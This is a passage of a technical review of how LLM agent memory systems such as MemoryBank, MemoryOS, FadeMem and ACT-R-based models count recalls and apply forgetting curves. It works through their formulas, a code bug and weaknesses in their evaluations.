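Each memory's retention follows the forgetting-curve formula R = e^(−t/S), where t is the time since the last recall, or since the memory's first mention if it has never been recalled. The strength S starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to S and resets t to 0. The stored text stays complete until the software deletes it, and R affects only when that happens.

Zhong and colleagues do not give a unit for t or the value of R below which a memory is deleted. They write only that recalling a memory makes it less likely to be forgotten. If we assume that t is in days and that the software deletes a memory once R falls below 0.1, a memory that is not recalled lasts S ln 10 days, or about 2.3 × S.

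| Recalls so far | S | Retention after one day | Retention after a week | Days until deletion | Increase from the latest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.001 | 2.3 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 4.6 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 9.2 | 33% |
| 10 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 25.3 | 10% |
| 100 | 101 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 232.6 | 1% |

Each recall adds 2.3 days to the time a memory can go without being recalled again. This doubles that time for a new memory but adds only a hundredth for one already recalled 99 times. The total has no upper limit, and after 158 recalls a memory can go unused for a year. In SuperLocalMemory V3.3, by contrast, strength grows logarithmically, so its growth keeps slowing.

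Whether the gain from recall levels off depends on which quantity the software uses. Retention can't exceed 1, so its gains shrink with each recall. The first recall raises next-day retention by 0.24, and the tenth raises it by less than 0.01. The difference between ten recalls and a hundred would therefore barely affect a ranking rule that used R, but it greatly affects a deletion rule.

### The reset and the added strength

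A recall does two things at once, and they last for different lengths of time. Take a memory that the agent recalls one day after storing it, and compare the full rule with versions that apply only half of it:

| What the recall changes | Retention at once | One day later | Two days later | Days from recall to deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.37 | 0.14 | deleted | 1.3 |
| Clock only | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 2.3 |
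| Strength only | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 3.6 |
| Both | 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 4.6 |

The clock reset accounts for most of the jump on the day of the recall, while the added strength extends the memory's remaining life more. In general, a recall after *a* idle days lengthens the remaining life by *a* + 2.3 days. The reset restores the *a* days that had elapsed, and the added strength contributes the other 2.3.

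Only the 2.3 days that each recall adds to a memory's lifetime carry over to later gaps between recalls. Suppose the agent recalls two memories today, one for the eleventh time and the other for the first. Both clocks are now at zero and both retentions are at 1, so the earlier resets no longer matter. But the first memory has strength 12 and the second has strength 2. Tomorrow their retentions will be 0.92 and 0.61, and without further recalls they will last 27.6 and 4.6 days.

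### Why the first few days matter most

A new memory has 2.3 days to get its first recall. If it gets one, it has 4.6 days to get the next, then 6.9, and so on, so the danger is greatest at the start. The effect is easy to calculate if recalls come at random moments, at an average rate of r per day for as long as the memory is in the store. The chance that a gap outlasts a memory of strength S is then 0.1^(rS), and the chance that the memory is never deleted is

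$$\prod_{S=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - 0.1^{\,rS}\right)$$

This probability is 89% for a memory recalled once a day on average, 59% for one recalled every two days, and 3% for one recalled once a week. For the memory of a peanut allergy that matters once every two weeks, it would be about 0.03%.

The few weekly memories that survive the early period are fairly safe afterwards. Once such a memory has been recalled ten times, its chance of lasting indefinitely is 91%, although the user needs it no more often than before. Of a hundred facts that each come up about once a week, the store would eventually keep only about three, and chance would decide which. This is a positive feedback effect, because each recall strengthens the memory and so makes it more likely to survive until the next recall. If a recall reset only the time elapsed, without adding strength, the risk of loss would be the same in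 every gap between recalls, and every memory would eventually disappear. A memory needed daily would last for nine recalls on average, and one needed weekly would usually disappear before its first recall.

These percentages are only a guide, because real recalls cluster around topics instead of happening at random. Clustering helps a memory whose topic comes up again in the next day or two, but hurts one whose topic isn't mentioned again for a month.

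### Where retention acts

MemoryBank searches its conversation turns and event summaries by embedding similarity alone. Zhong and colleagues use retention, R, for forgetting but not for this search. A memory with a retention of 0.11 and a similarity of 0.80 therefore ranks above one with a retention of 1 and a similarity of 0.79, and recalling a memory a hundred times does not directly raise its rank. Recall affects later rankings only indirectly, by changing which memories are deleted and so no longer appear in the search.

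Deleting a conversation turn doesn't always remove its content. The event summaries are separate memories that a search can find on their own. SiliconFriend also adds an overall summary of events and the portrait of the user to its prompt, whatever the search returns. A user's stage fright may therefore still influence replies through the portrait long after the conversation about it is deleted.

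The exponential formula matters less here than its prominence suggests. Zhong and colleagues call it the Ebbinghaus forgetting curve, after Hermann Ebbinghaus, the nineteenth-century psychologist who measured his own forgetting of nonsense syllables. He measured "savings", the effort that earlier study saves when a person learns the same material again, and *Some data on the shape of the forgetting curve* points out that his formula of 1885 is not a literal exponential. The database company OceanBase gives it in OceanBase's *From Neurons to Code*:

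$$b = \frac{100\,k}{(\log t)^{c} + k}$$

with b the percentage saved, t the time in minutes, k ≈ 1.84 and c ≈ 1.25. With logarithms to base 10, this gives savings of 30% after a day and still 21% after 31 days. OceanBase adds that an exponential approximates the data just as well, which is hard to accept. An exponential that starts at 100% and falls to 30% in a day is below 0.1% within a week. Later researchers described forgetting by a power law, as Matuschak, in *Forgetting curve*, notes, and a power law also has a long tail.

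However, the shape of the curve hardly matters when memories are deleted at a fixed threshold. Any curve that depends only on t/S makes a memory's lifetime proportional to S. With R = 1/(1 + t/S), a memory would last 9 × S days instead of 2.3 × S, but a recall would still double the lifetime of a new memory and add a tenth to that of a memory with nine recalls. A designer could get the same behaviour without a curve by deleting each memory when its idle time exceeds a fixed number of days times its strength. The shape matters if R affects the ranking or is used as a probability, and the code that Zhong and colleagues released uses R as a probability.

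### The released code

*Memory Implement in Agent Application*, a set of programming notes in Chinese, reproduces parts of that code. The search function returns the top k memories by similarity, as in the paper. The function for the forgetting curve takes t in days, and its accompanying comment explains that a higher strength means slower forgetting. The line that does the calculation, however, is

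`math.exp(-t / 5*S)`

Python evaluates division and multiplication from left to right, so it divides t by 5 and then multiplies by S. The code therefore computes e^(−tS/5), and a higher strength means faster forgetting. With brackets around 5*S, the line would match the comment and the published rule, except that decay would be five times slower. The brackets were presumably left out by mistake.

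| S | Retention after one day, as quoted | With the brackets added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 0.11 | 0.98 |

If recalls update the strength and the date as the paper describes, the line as quoted reverses the effect of strength. Resetting the date still raises retention straight away, but the added strength then makes the memory fade faster. For example, if the agent recalls a memory with a strength of 1 after one idle day, its retention one day after the recall is 0.67, the same as it would have been without the recall. A day later it is 0.45, compared with 0.55 without the recall. Memories that the agent recalls often would therefore fade fastest once the conversation moved on. SourcePulse's *MemoryBank-SiliconFriend*, a directory entry for the code, lists the last change as three years old, so the line has probably stayed the same.

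The code also differs from the threshold rule in that it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each memory and forgets the memory if the number exceeds R. Even a memory with high retention can therefore be forgotten. Each run of the forgetting routine makes a new draw, so running it more often makes forgetting more likely.

Suppose the forgetting code runs once a day, forgotten memories don't return, and the brackets are in place. Without a recall, a memory with a strength of 1 is then more likely than not to be gone by the third day, and one with a strength of 11 by the ninth. With eleven times the strength, the second memory lasts only about three times as long, because a memory that lives longer also has to survive more random draws. So even the corrected code would give stronger memories a much smaller survival advantage than the threshold rule, under which lifetime grows in proportion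 to S.

The effect of recall in a system built on MemoryBank thus depends on which version is used. The published formula with a threshold produces strong positive feedback, the corrected code with daily draws produces weaker positive feedback, and the code as quoted has a strength term that shortens memories' lifetimes.

### Ten recalls in one minute

Zhong and colleagues cite the spacing effect as one of the principles behind their rule. In their summary, regularly reviewing learned material resets the forgetting curve and makes it less steep. But S counts recalls regardless of when they happened. Ten recalls raise it from 1 to 11 whether they occur within a minute or over a month, and under the threshold rule the memory can then go 25 days without another recall.

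A late recall gains more from the clock reset than an early one, but the next reset erases that advantage. Matuschak's *Two-component model of memory* describes a model of human memory in which the lasting gain depends on timing, because retrieval appears to increase a memory's stability more when the person was closer to forgetting it. MemoryBank instead adds 1 to a memory's strength at each recall, regardless of timing.

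This matters for a chatbot, where a conversation can stay on one topic for many messages. SiliconFriend uses the user's current conversation as its search query. If each search counts as a recall, twenty messages about a break-up could raise the strength of one old memory from 1 to 21 in a single evening, enough to keep it for 48 days. A fact that proves useful in five separate conversations, never more than a few days apart, reaches a strength of only 6 and lasts 14 days. A minimum interval between updates, like the one-hour limit in Redis, would remove most of this difference. It would help more here than in Redis, where repeated accesses don't accumulate.

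Zhong and colleagues call the rule "an exploratory and highly simplified memory updating model" and note that forgetting differs between people and between kinds of information. Anyone who adopts the formula because it is "the Ebbinghaus curve" is therefore assuming more psychological accuracy than they claim.

### What the evaluation measured

To test recall on a larger scale, Zhong and colleagues had ChatGPT play 15 users with different personalities and interests, and generated ten days of conversations with them. In the later conference version, they give the number of topics as 450. They then wrote 194 questions about these conversations, half in English and half in Chinese, and put them to three versions of SiliconFriend, based on ChatGPT, ChatGLM and BELLE. Human annotators judged whether the search had found the right memory, whether the answer was correct and whether it was coherent,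 and ranked the three versions' answers.

The search found the right memory for 71% to 86% of the questions, depending on the model and language. Scores for correct answers, with half a point for a partly correct one, ranged from 0.42 to 0.72. These results show that an agent with a memory store can answer questions about earlier conversations, but not whether forgetting helped, because the test compared three language models that all used MemoryBank. Zhong and colleagues list the design's ability to work with or without the forgetting mechanism as a strength, but they don't compare scores for the two settings.

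An example in the paper makes it unclear how much the chatbot forgot. On 3 May a user asks for ways to relieve stress, and on 10 May the researchers ask what the chatbot recommended. All three versions answer correctly. At a strength of 1, with t in days, the memory's retention after those seven days would be 0.001. With a threshold of 0.1, the software would have deleted it on 5 May unless a conversation had recalled it by then. Perhaps forgetting was switched off, ran on a slower scale, or was delayed because the memory was recalled in between. The high retrieval accuracy over the whole ten-day history would also have been hard to achieve if the store had lost most unused memories after two or three days.

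A ten-day history is also short for testing the rule, since after four recalls a memory can go 11.5 days without another. Measuring what the rule contributes would take months of conversation and at least four versions of the same agent: one that forgets nothing, one that deletes by age alone, one in which recall resets the clock, and one in which recall also increases the memory's strength. The questions would have to include facts that rarely come up but matter when they do, because the rule is most likely to delete those.

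With ChatGLM in Chinese, the search found the right memory for 84% of the questions, but the answers scored only 0.42 for correctness. The rule would add 1 to a memory's strength, S, for each of these recalls, including those that led to a wrong answer. A high S is therefore weak evidence that a memory is useful, as is a high retrieval count in MemX.

### A companion toy with the same rule

Gupta and Hsu (2026) still used the rule three years later in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices*. They designed a talking toy for children that runs entirely on a small built-in computer, so that no conversation leaves the device. The computer has 8 gigabytes of memory and runs a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters. While the child is talking, the toy only searches its stored memories, which keeps replies fast. Once the child has been silent for long enough, the toy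 extracts new memories from the conversation and merges them with old ones.

Each long-term memory has an insertion time, a time of last use and a strength. Whenever a search retrieves a memory, the toy adds 1 to its strength and updates its time of last use. Gupta and Hsu count t in days since last use, a point that MemoryBank left open. The toy drops a memory when its retention falls below a threshold, R_min, for which they give no value. As in MemoryBank, retention does not affect the search, which ranks memories by cosine similarity and discards those below a minimum similarity. Forgetting keeps the store smaller, which makes it faster to search and, Gupta and Hsu hope, leads it to return better memories.

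In Gupta and Hsu's tests, the toy did better on most measures than the same language model without memory, and about as well as GPT-3.5, an older and larger model. But they state that forgetting had no effect on the scores, because they did not simulate the passage of time, and that they included the forgetting mechanism mainly to present a system ready for production. With t close to 0 throughout, R stays close to 1 whatever the strength, so a memory recalled 50 times and one never recalled are equally safe from being forgotten.

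The toy deletes memories only in the quiet phase after a conversation, once it has extracted the new ones. A memory whose retention fell below the threshold days ago is therefore still there when the child next picks up the toy, and recalling it during that conversation resets its clock before the next deletion. So if a child plays with the toy once a week, the toy doesn't lose all its memories between sessions, even though the 2.3-day figure suggests it would.

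Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the child mentions a new puppy one Saturday. By the following Saturday the memory's retention is 0.001, but the toy can still find it. If the conversation doesn't trigger a recall, the toy deletes the memory that evening. If the puppy comes up once, the strength rises to 2, which gives a retention of 0.03 a week later, so the memory needs another recall on the third Saturday to survive. It needs a strength of 4 to survive a whole session without a recall, since its retention at the end is then 0.17. It can reach that strength through one recall on each of three successive Saturdays, or through three in the same conversation.

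## Counting accesses: linear counts, logarithms and caps

Unlike a last-access time, a count keeps the effect of earlier recalls. Suppose an agent recalled a memory about a wedding 40 times last year and never since, and has recalled a memory about the user's new job five times this month. A ranking by count puts the wedding memory first, even though the job memory was accessed more recently. Unless the counts are reduced somehow, the job memory needs another 35 recalls to match the wedding memory, however long ago the wedding memory was last recalled.

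MemoryBank's strength is a count of this kind. Other designs pass the number of recalls through a power, a logarithm or a fraction that approaches 1, or make recalls count for less as they age. The amount of feedback depends on how much later recalls still add. Besides ranking and deletion, a count can affect promotion, which moves memories to a more permanent tier of the store.

### One point per recall

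Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Memory OS of AI Agent*, use the plainest count. Their system, MemoryOS, keeps the latest seven exchanges with the user in a short-term queue. It groups older exchanges by topic into segments, which form a mid-term store, and extracts lasting facts and traits from the segments for a long-term profile. Each segment has a "heat":

$$\text{heat} = N_{\text{visit}} + L + e^{-\Delta t/\mu}$$

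N_visit is the number of times a search has retrieved the segment, L is the number of exchanges in it, and Δt is the time since the last retrieval. The constant μ is ten million seconds, or about 116 days. The general formula weights each term, but Kang and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

A visit is therefore a retrieval. The search picks the five segments that best match the user's message, then the best-matching exchanges within them, and then updates the segment's visit count and retrieval time. Kang and colleagues don't specify whether a segment gets a visit if none of its exchanges is finally selected. If such segments do get visits, every message adds five, some to poor matches.

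Each visit adds 1 to a segment's score, whether it is the first or the eleventh. A year without a visit lowers the score by only 0.96, because the recency term starts at 1 and can't fall below 0. A single visit therefore raises the score by more than any amount of idle time can lower it.

MemoryOS searches by embeddings and keywords, not heat. It uses heat to decide which segment to drop when the mid-term store exceeds 200 segments, and which segments contribute to the long-term profile (those with a heat above 5). After a segment contributes, the software resets its L to zero. For example, a segment about a holiday planned a year ago might have 20 visits, and one about a project that began this week might have eight exchanges and three visits. Once both have contributed to the profile, the holiday segment has a heat of 20.04 and the project segment about 4, so MemoryOS would drop the project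 first if space ran out. Caches that evict the least frequently used item have the same weakness, and their designers usually fix it by reducing the counts over time.

The promotion rule has a similar problem. A segment with five exchanges passes the threshold with no visits, while a segment with one exchange needs four visits. Resetting L is supposed to prevent redundant transfers, but the formula never resets the visit count. After five visits the heat stays above 5, so under the published rule the segment would qualify for transfer at every check. Promotion matters because MemoryOS adds all of the user's recorded traits to every prompt, whatever the search returns.

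On LoCoMo, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model, MemoryOS had an average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 36.2, compared with 26.6 for A-Mem, which links notes into a network, and 6.8 for MemoryBank. Kang and colleagues conclude from MemoryBank's result that decay alone is not enough. But MemoryBank used 432 tokens of retrieved text per answer and MemoryOS used 3,874, so the difference in scores may have little to do with decay. In their ablation tests, Kang and colleagues removed the whole mid-term store, the profile, or the links between exchanges, but never the heat score alone. The conversations averaged only 300 turns, so the mid-term store probably never reached 200 segments and heat-based eviction may never have run.

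### A linear count inside a forgetting curve

A linear count can have a far from linear effect on ranking. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Life Project*, built animated 3D characters that talk with each other over a series of episodes and store events and thoughts as they go. They found that the memory system of Generative Agents keeps growing, which makes the relevant entries harder to retrieve, and added a forgetting curve to counter this:

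$$r = a + (1-a)\,e^{-k\,\Delta T/(2Np)}$$

N is the number of times the character has accessed the memory, p is the memory's poignancy on a scale from 1 to 9, and ΔT is the number of episodes since the last recollection. The constants a and k have no published values. Cai and colleagues call r the "forgetting rate", although a higher r means that the character remembers better. The search multiplies r by the cosine similarity and ignores a memory once r falls below a threshold.

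Suppose a is 0, k is 1 and the threshold is 0.1, and take a memory of poignancy 5 that has been idle for ten episodes. N must start at 1, since 0 would mean division by zero. The first recall then raises r from 0.37 to 0.61, a gain of 65%, even without counting the reset of ΔT. The count's effect on ranking levels off quickly, and the eleventh recall raises r only from 0.913 to 0.920, a gain of 0.8%.

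The effect of recall on forgetting doesn't saturate. Each recall, early or late, delays forgetting by 23 episodes. Because the formula multiplies the count by the poignancy, the delay is 41 episodes for a memory of poignancy 9 and fewer than five for a memory of poignancy 1. Recall therefore widens the gap between dramatic and mundane memories.

A memory that drops out can't return, even if its text stays in the store, because only a recall can raise r and the search no longer considers that memory. Since r never falls below the constant a, no memory drops out if a is at or above the threshold.

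Cai and colleagues tested the characters' long-term consistency by having human evaluators rate the development of plots and psychological states from 1 to 9. The characters scored higher than Generative Agents, and scored lower when the researchers removed the personality examples, the reflection step or the planning of new topics. Every version of the characters kept the access count and the forgetting curve, so the ratings provide little evidence about the effect of either.

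### Powers

Mnemex's *Temporal Decay Scoring Algorithm* (2025), the documentation of an open-source memory tool, raises the count to the power 0.6 so that later uses add less. With an exponential decay and a half-life of three days, the score is

$$\text{score} = n^{0.6}\cdot 2^{-t/3}\cdot s$$

where n is the number of uses, t is the number of days since the last one, and s is an importance multiplier between 0 and 2, normally 1. Mnemex deletes a memory when its score falls below 0.05 and promotes it to long-term storage at 0.65. The exponent resembles the reinforcement exponent g of the urn models, but it would act as one only if Mnemex recalled memories in proportion to this score.

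If a new memory starts with a count of 1, the first recall multiplies its score by 1.52. That adds only 1.8 days to its life, because the score halves every three days. A memory with a count of 1 lasts 13.0 days without use, one with a count of 2 lasts 14.8, and one with a count of 100 lasts 24.9. The lifetime therefore grows with the logarithm of the count, even though the score grows as a power of it.

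This result depends on the exponential. Mnemex also offers a power-law decay, which is in fact its default:

$$f(t) = \left(1+\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

If α is 1 and the half-life is still three days, a new memory lasts 57 days, and the first recall extends this to 88. With a count of 100, it would last more than two and a half years. The choice of curve hardly mattered for deletion in MemoryBank, but it matters in Mnemex because the count multiplies the curve instead of stretching its time axis. The curve's tail therefore determines how much longer a recall keeps a memory.

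The promotion rule is hard to reconcile with the examples in Mnemex's documentation. The documentation lists a memory with a count of 1, used six hours ago, as one to keep in short-term storage, but its score of 0.944 is above the 0.65 threshold, so the rule would promote it. Under the exponential decay, every ordinary new memory scores above 0.65 for its first 45 hours, even if it is never recalled.

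A second rule promotes memories with at least five uses "within 14 days". The accompanying code checks whether the memory itself is at most 14 days old, so a memory from last year can't qualify this way even if the agent has used it five times this week. At a count of 5, the score stays above 0.65 for six days after the last use anyway, so the second rule matters only for young memories that have gone unused for more than six days.

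### Logarithms

The full formula for memory strength in *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* adds other factors to the logarithm of the access count:

$$S = 2\ln(1+n) + \text{terms for importance, confirmations and emotion}$$

The first recall adds 1.39 to S and the eleventh adds 0.17. The half-lives in the paper's simulation show that S is in hours. The system treats a memory as forgotten once its retention, e^(−t/S), falls to 0.05, which takes about 3S hours. The first recall therefore makes a memory last 4.2 hours longer, and the eleventh half an hour longer.

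A logarithm has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that on this time scale it acts almost like a cap. If the other terms contribute nothing, a memory needs 54 accesses to survive a day without being accessed again, about 3,000 to survive two days, and about 1.5 trillion to survive a week. A system for coding assistants presumably has to remember things over a weekend, so it would have to rely mainly on the other terms or a longer time unit.

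The simulation followed 170 facts over 30 days. Twenty facts that the simulated user accessed daily ended with a strength of 11.28, while 100 facts accessed only once ended at 1.69. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* presents this 6.7-fold difference as evidence that the forgetting rule separates used from unused memories, and calls the access count the dominant factor. But the daily facts also had higher importance (0.7 against 0.2) and three confirmations each, while the single-access facts had none. Under the formula, the access count contributes about 6.9 of the 11.28 and 1.4 of the 1.69, so it accounts for a little under 60% of the difference.

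There is a bigger problem with the remaining 50 facts, which are accessed every three days. Their final strength of 6.67 gives them a life of 20 hours, so they would pass the deletion threshold long before their next access. The simulation must have let them come back. If a real store deleted them on time, they would be gone by the third day and their access counts could never grow.

A memory with few recalls could also rank lower, because the design stores embeddings less precisely as memories fade. Active memories get 32 bits per number, and fading ones get 8, then 4, and finally 2. In a test on 18,840 query-fact pairs, cosine similarity ranked the full-precision copy of a fact above its 4-bit copy in 85.6% of cases, and the paper's own distance measure did so in all of them. However, the current release keeps every embedding at full precision by default, so the count doesn't affect ranking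 in this way unless that setting is changed.

On LoCoMo, the system answered 70.4% of 304 questions correctly, compared with 74.8% for its predecessor, which had no forgetting curve. The paper attributes the drop to a more complicated search with seven channels instead of four. It reports no comparison with forgetting switched off, so the effect of the access count on answers is unknown.

mnemo_core's *decay.rs*, part of the source code of an open-source memory library, puts the logarithm outside the decay:

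$$\text{weight} = \min\left(1,\; 2^{-t/7} + 0.05\log_2(1+n)\right)$$

with t in days since the last access. The library combines this weight with embedding similarity, keyword matches and recency to rank memories. The first recall adds 0.05 and the eleventh 0.006. Right after a recall the weight is 1 whatever the count, so the count makes no difference until the first term has decayed a little.

The second term never decays. After one recall, a memory's weight can't fall below 0.05, the weight of an unrecalled memory that is 30 days old. After 11 recalls the minimum is 0.18, equivalent to an age of 17 days, and after 31 it is 0.25, equivalent to 14 days. When memories have been idle for several months, their weights depend almost entirely on the count, so a burst of recalls in the first week can still determine their order years later. According to a comment in the code, the default values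 come from "a quick LongMemEval_M sweep, not from a paper", but the comment includes no scores. LongMemEval is a benchmark of questions about long chat histories.

### Counts that level off or fade

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, combine a hard ceiling with fading. Each memory has an importance

$$I = \alpha\,\text{rel} + \beta\,\frac{f}{1+f} + \gamma\,\text{rec}$$

in which rel is the memory's relevance to the recent conversation, rec is its recency since creation, and f is its access frequency. The fraction rises from 0 to 0.5 at the first recall. The eleventh, if f is a plain count, adds less than 0.008. No number of recalls can take the fraction above 1.

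In practice, f is a sum in which every past access counts for less as it ages:

$$f = \sum_j e^{-\kappa\,(t-t_j)}$$

where t_j is the time of access j. Wei and colleagues do not give a value for κ. If an access loses half its weight every week, ten recalls today and one recall today lead to the following values of f/(1+f):

| Weeks without further recall | Ten recalls | One recall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
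| 0 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The nine extra recalls raise the peak barely higher than a few recalls would, but they delay the decline. Their advantage grows for two weeks before it disappears. Early recalls therefore eventually lose their effect, unlike in mnemo_core or MemoryOS.

Importance slows a memory's decay and also decides its layer. A memory moves to the long-term layer when its importance reaches 0.7 and moves back only if its importance falls below 0.3. At zero importance, the half-life formula gives 5.0 days in the short-term layer and 11.3 days in the long-term layer. A recall that raises a memory's importance only slightly can therefore more than double its half-life if the increase pushes it over the 0.7 threshold.

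Each access also raises the memory's current strength v, a number between 0 and 1, by

$$\Delta v\,(1-v)\,e^{-n/N}$$

where n counts the accesses in a recent window of days and Δv and N are constants. This boost has two brakes. A memory near full strength has little left to gain, and frequent accesses within the window shrink the increment. If N is 5, ten recent accesses reduce it to 14% of its full size. The system deletes memories whose strength gets too low or that have been dormant for too long. Wei and colleagues give no rule by which strength or importance enters the search, so the published feedback runs through survival.

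In a simulation of 30 days of conversation, FadeMem kept 82.1% of the critical facts while storing 55% of the memories. Mem0, a widely used memory service, kept 78.4% while storing everything. The 45% reduction in storage comes from the whole FadeMem system, which merges related memories as well as deleting weak ones. The result most directly related to access counts is that 23% of low-importance memories moved to the long-term layer because of their access patterns, but Wei and colleagues do not report whether those memories later proved useful.

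Their ablations on LoCoMo leave the count in place too. The full system scored an F1 of 29.4 on questions that require several facts. The score dropped to 13.6 without merging, 19.5 without the two layers, and 22.9 without the handling of contradictions. Removing the layers removes one of the things that access frequency controls, but also the two decay curves and their separate capacities. An ablation with f fixed at zero would have measured the effect of access frequency directly.

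Another way to make early recalls fade is to divide the count by the elapsed time. *CAMeR* (Lai, 2026) does this in an experimental version of its memory system. Every memory in CAMeR has a weight between 0 and 1, and the search ranks memories by weight times cosine similarity. In each round of conversation, the weight shrinks by 1%, and a memory that matches the user's message gains 0.2, up to 1. In the experimental version, a neural network with 81 parameters instead sets each memory's rate of decay from its weight, the number of rounds since its last use, and its normalized frequency, n/t, where n is the count and t is the number of the current round.

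At round 100, the first use and the eleventh each add 0.01 to this frequency. Ten uses in the first 20 rounds give a frequency of 0.5 at round 20, which falls to 0.1 by round 100 if the memory isn't used again. Since t counts from the start of the conversation, a memory added at round 50 can't exceed about 0.5 by round 100, even if every message uses it. The effect of a given frequency on decay depends on what the network has learned, so the gain from a recall isn't fixed.

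In a test with 14 memories and 20 rounds, the network's learned decay did worse than a fixed loss of 1% per round, with an average weight of 0.230 against 0.936. Lai blames the small training set of about 280 examples. The design also contributed, since the network could choose only rates that keep between 80% and 99% of the weight per round. It could therefore make forgetting faster than the fixed rate but never slower, however often a memory came up in the conversation. A high average weight is also not good in itself. A version that reinforced every memory in every round reached 1.000, but Lai rejects it because it no longer distinguishes between memories. The result is therefore poor evidence against using access frequency.

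CAMeR has a second, linear count, which halves a memory's rate of decay after about 50 uses. Removing it made no difference in the same test, but the test ran for only 20 rounds, so no memory could have reached 50 uses.

Lai also compared CAMeR with a version of SuperLocalMemory, whose average weight fell to 0.036 over 100 rounds. That version starts with a strength of 5 rounds and adds 2 at each review, which is a linear rule like MemoryBank's. The published design uses a logarithm instead, so this result is not evidence against the logarithmic rule.

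The shapes differ most in how much a late recall still adds. In the table, the gains are in the units of each count term, before any weight or multiplier outside it:

| Design | Count term | First recall adds | Eleventh recall adds | Eleventh as a share of first | What the term affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | n | 1 | 1 | 100% | Eviction, promotion |
| Digital Life Project | n, inside a forgetting curve | 1 | 1 | 100% | Ranking, forgetting |
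| CAMeR, experimental version, round 100 | n/t | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% | Learned rate of decay |
| Mnemex | n^0.6 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 44% | Deletion, promotion |
| SuperLocalMemory V3.3 | 2 ln(1 + n) | 1.39 | 0.17 | 13% | Deletion, precision of embeddings |
| mnemo_core | 0.05 log₂(1 + n) | 0.05 | 0.006 | 13% | Ranking |
| FadeMem, before fading | n/(1 + n) | 0.50 | 0.008 | 1.5% | Rate of decay, layer |

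### Counts outside the loop

CAMeR's weights affect ranking, but recalling a memory doesn't raise its weight. The weight in effect counts how often the memory's topic comes up. It rises when the memory's match with the user's message exceeds a threshold, whether or not the memory reaches the context window. With five places in the window, a sixth-ranked memory above the threshold gains the same 0.2 as the first. The match depends only on embeddings and keywords, so a memory's current weight doesn't affect whether it gains more.

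The accuracy of such a count depends on its test for a match. In Lai's example, a memory about the user's pet python has a match score of 0.31 for a question about Python libraries for web scraping. The paper lists this memory as rejected, but the threshold is 0.25, so the published rule would reinforce it. In one run on synthetic conversations, ranking by weight and similarity together improved search precision by only 0.008 over similarity alone.

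*EffGen* (2026) describes a framework that helps small language models work as agents. Each long-term record includes an access count, but the search orders its results mainly by importance and timestamp. Importance depends on a manual rating and the record's type, length and keywords, so even frequent recall does not change a memory's rank. The software uses the count only during consolidation, when it combines the count with importance and age in a separate score.

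## Activation models from psychology and the effect of spacing

FadeMem adds up a memory's past accesses, giving each one less weight as it ages. Psychologists have used a similar sum since the early 1990s, and it is central to memory in ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), a long-running computer model of human thinking. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory in language-model agents, traces the idea of decaying activation to ACT-R. The research behind ACT-R also gives a reason past recalls should make later ones easier.

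### Base-level activation

ACT-R gives each memory a base-level activation:

$$B = \ln\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j^{-d}\right)$$

n is the number of past uses, t_j is the time since use j, and d is the decay rate, usually 0.5. With t in days, a use four days ago counts half as much as a use one day ago, and a use a year ago counts about a twentieth as much.

Suppose an agent used one memory once, four days ago, and another ten times that same day. Today it either recalls each memory once more or does not. The table shows the results a day later.

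| Earlier uses | Sum without today's recall | Sum with it | B without | B with | Gain in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 | −0.80 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 4.47 | 5.47 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.20 |

The recall raises activation much less for the memory with ten uses than for the memory with one, but it adds exactly 1 to the sum inside the logarithm in both cases. Up to a constant factor, that sum represents the need odds, the chance that the memory is needed now divided by the chance that it isn't. *An ACT-R Model of the Spacing Effect*, by Pavlik and Anderson, gives this correspondence as one reason for taking the logarithm. An eleventh recall therefore adds as much to the odds as a second one does, so the logarithm by itself doesn't protect against runaway reinforcement.

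In the formula, the contribution of a use goes to infinity as t approaches zero. At d = 0.5, one recall a second ago counts as much as 294 recalls a day ago, so software that uses the formula needs to set a minimum age for each use.

Base-level activation covers only a memory's history. As *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, ACT-R adds a second term for the cues of the moment:

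$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}$$

where W_j is the attention given to cue j and S_ji is the strength of the link from that cue to memory i. In an agent, embedding similarity usually does the work of the second term, and its scale then matters a great deal. If a designer simply added B to a cosine similarity between 0 and 1, the gain of 1.17 in the table would outweigh any possible difference in relevance.

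### How noise sets the reinforcement exponent

ACT-R adds random noise to activation, so the most active memory doesn't always win. When a memory competes only with a threshold τ, its chance of recall is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{(\tau-B)/s}}$$

where s is the amount of noise. When several memories compete, a common form of the rule makes each one's chance proportional to e^(B/s). Since B is a logarithm, this gives

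$$P(i) \propto \left(\sum_j t_{ij}^{-d}\right)^{1/s}$$

The exponent 1/s acts like the reinforcement exponent g in the urn models, so recalls tend to spread out when s is above 1 and to concentrate on one memory when s is below 1. But old uses lose weight over time, unlike balls in an urn, so the exponent is only a guide to long-run behavior.

Pavlik and Anderson fitted two sets of human data with noise values of 0.252 and 0.4, equivalent to exponents of about 4 and 2.5. ACT-R's usual formula for competition replaces s with √2·s, which lowers the exponents to 2.8 and 1.8. With either formula, an agent that used these values for competing memories would be in the range where one memory tends to dominate recall. The values were fitted to human recall by comparing a memory's activation with a threshold rather than with other memories, so they are a poor default for an agent's ranking. A plain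 top-k rule has no noise, so even a small lead in activation decides between equally relevant memories.

### Why past use predicts future need

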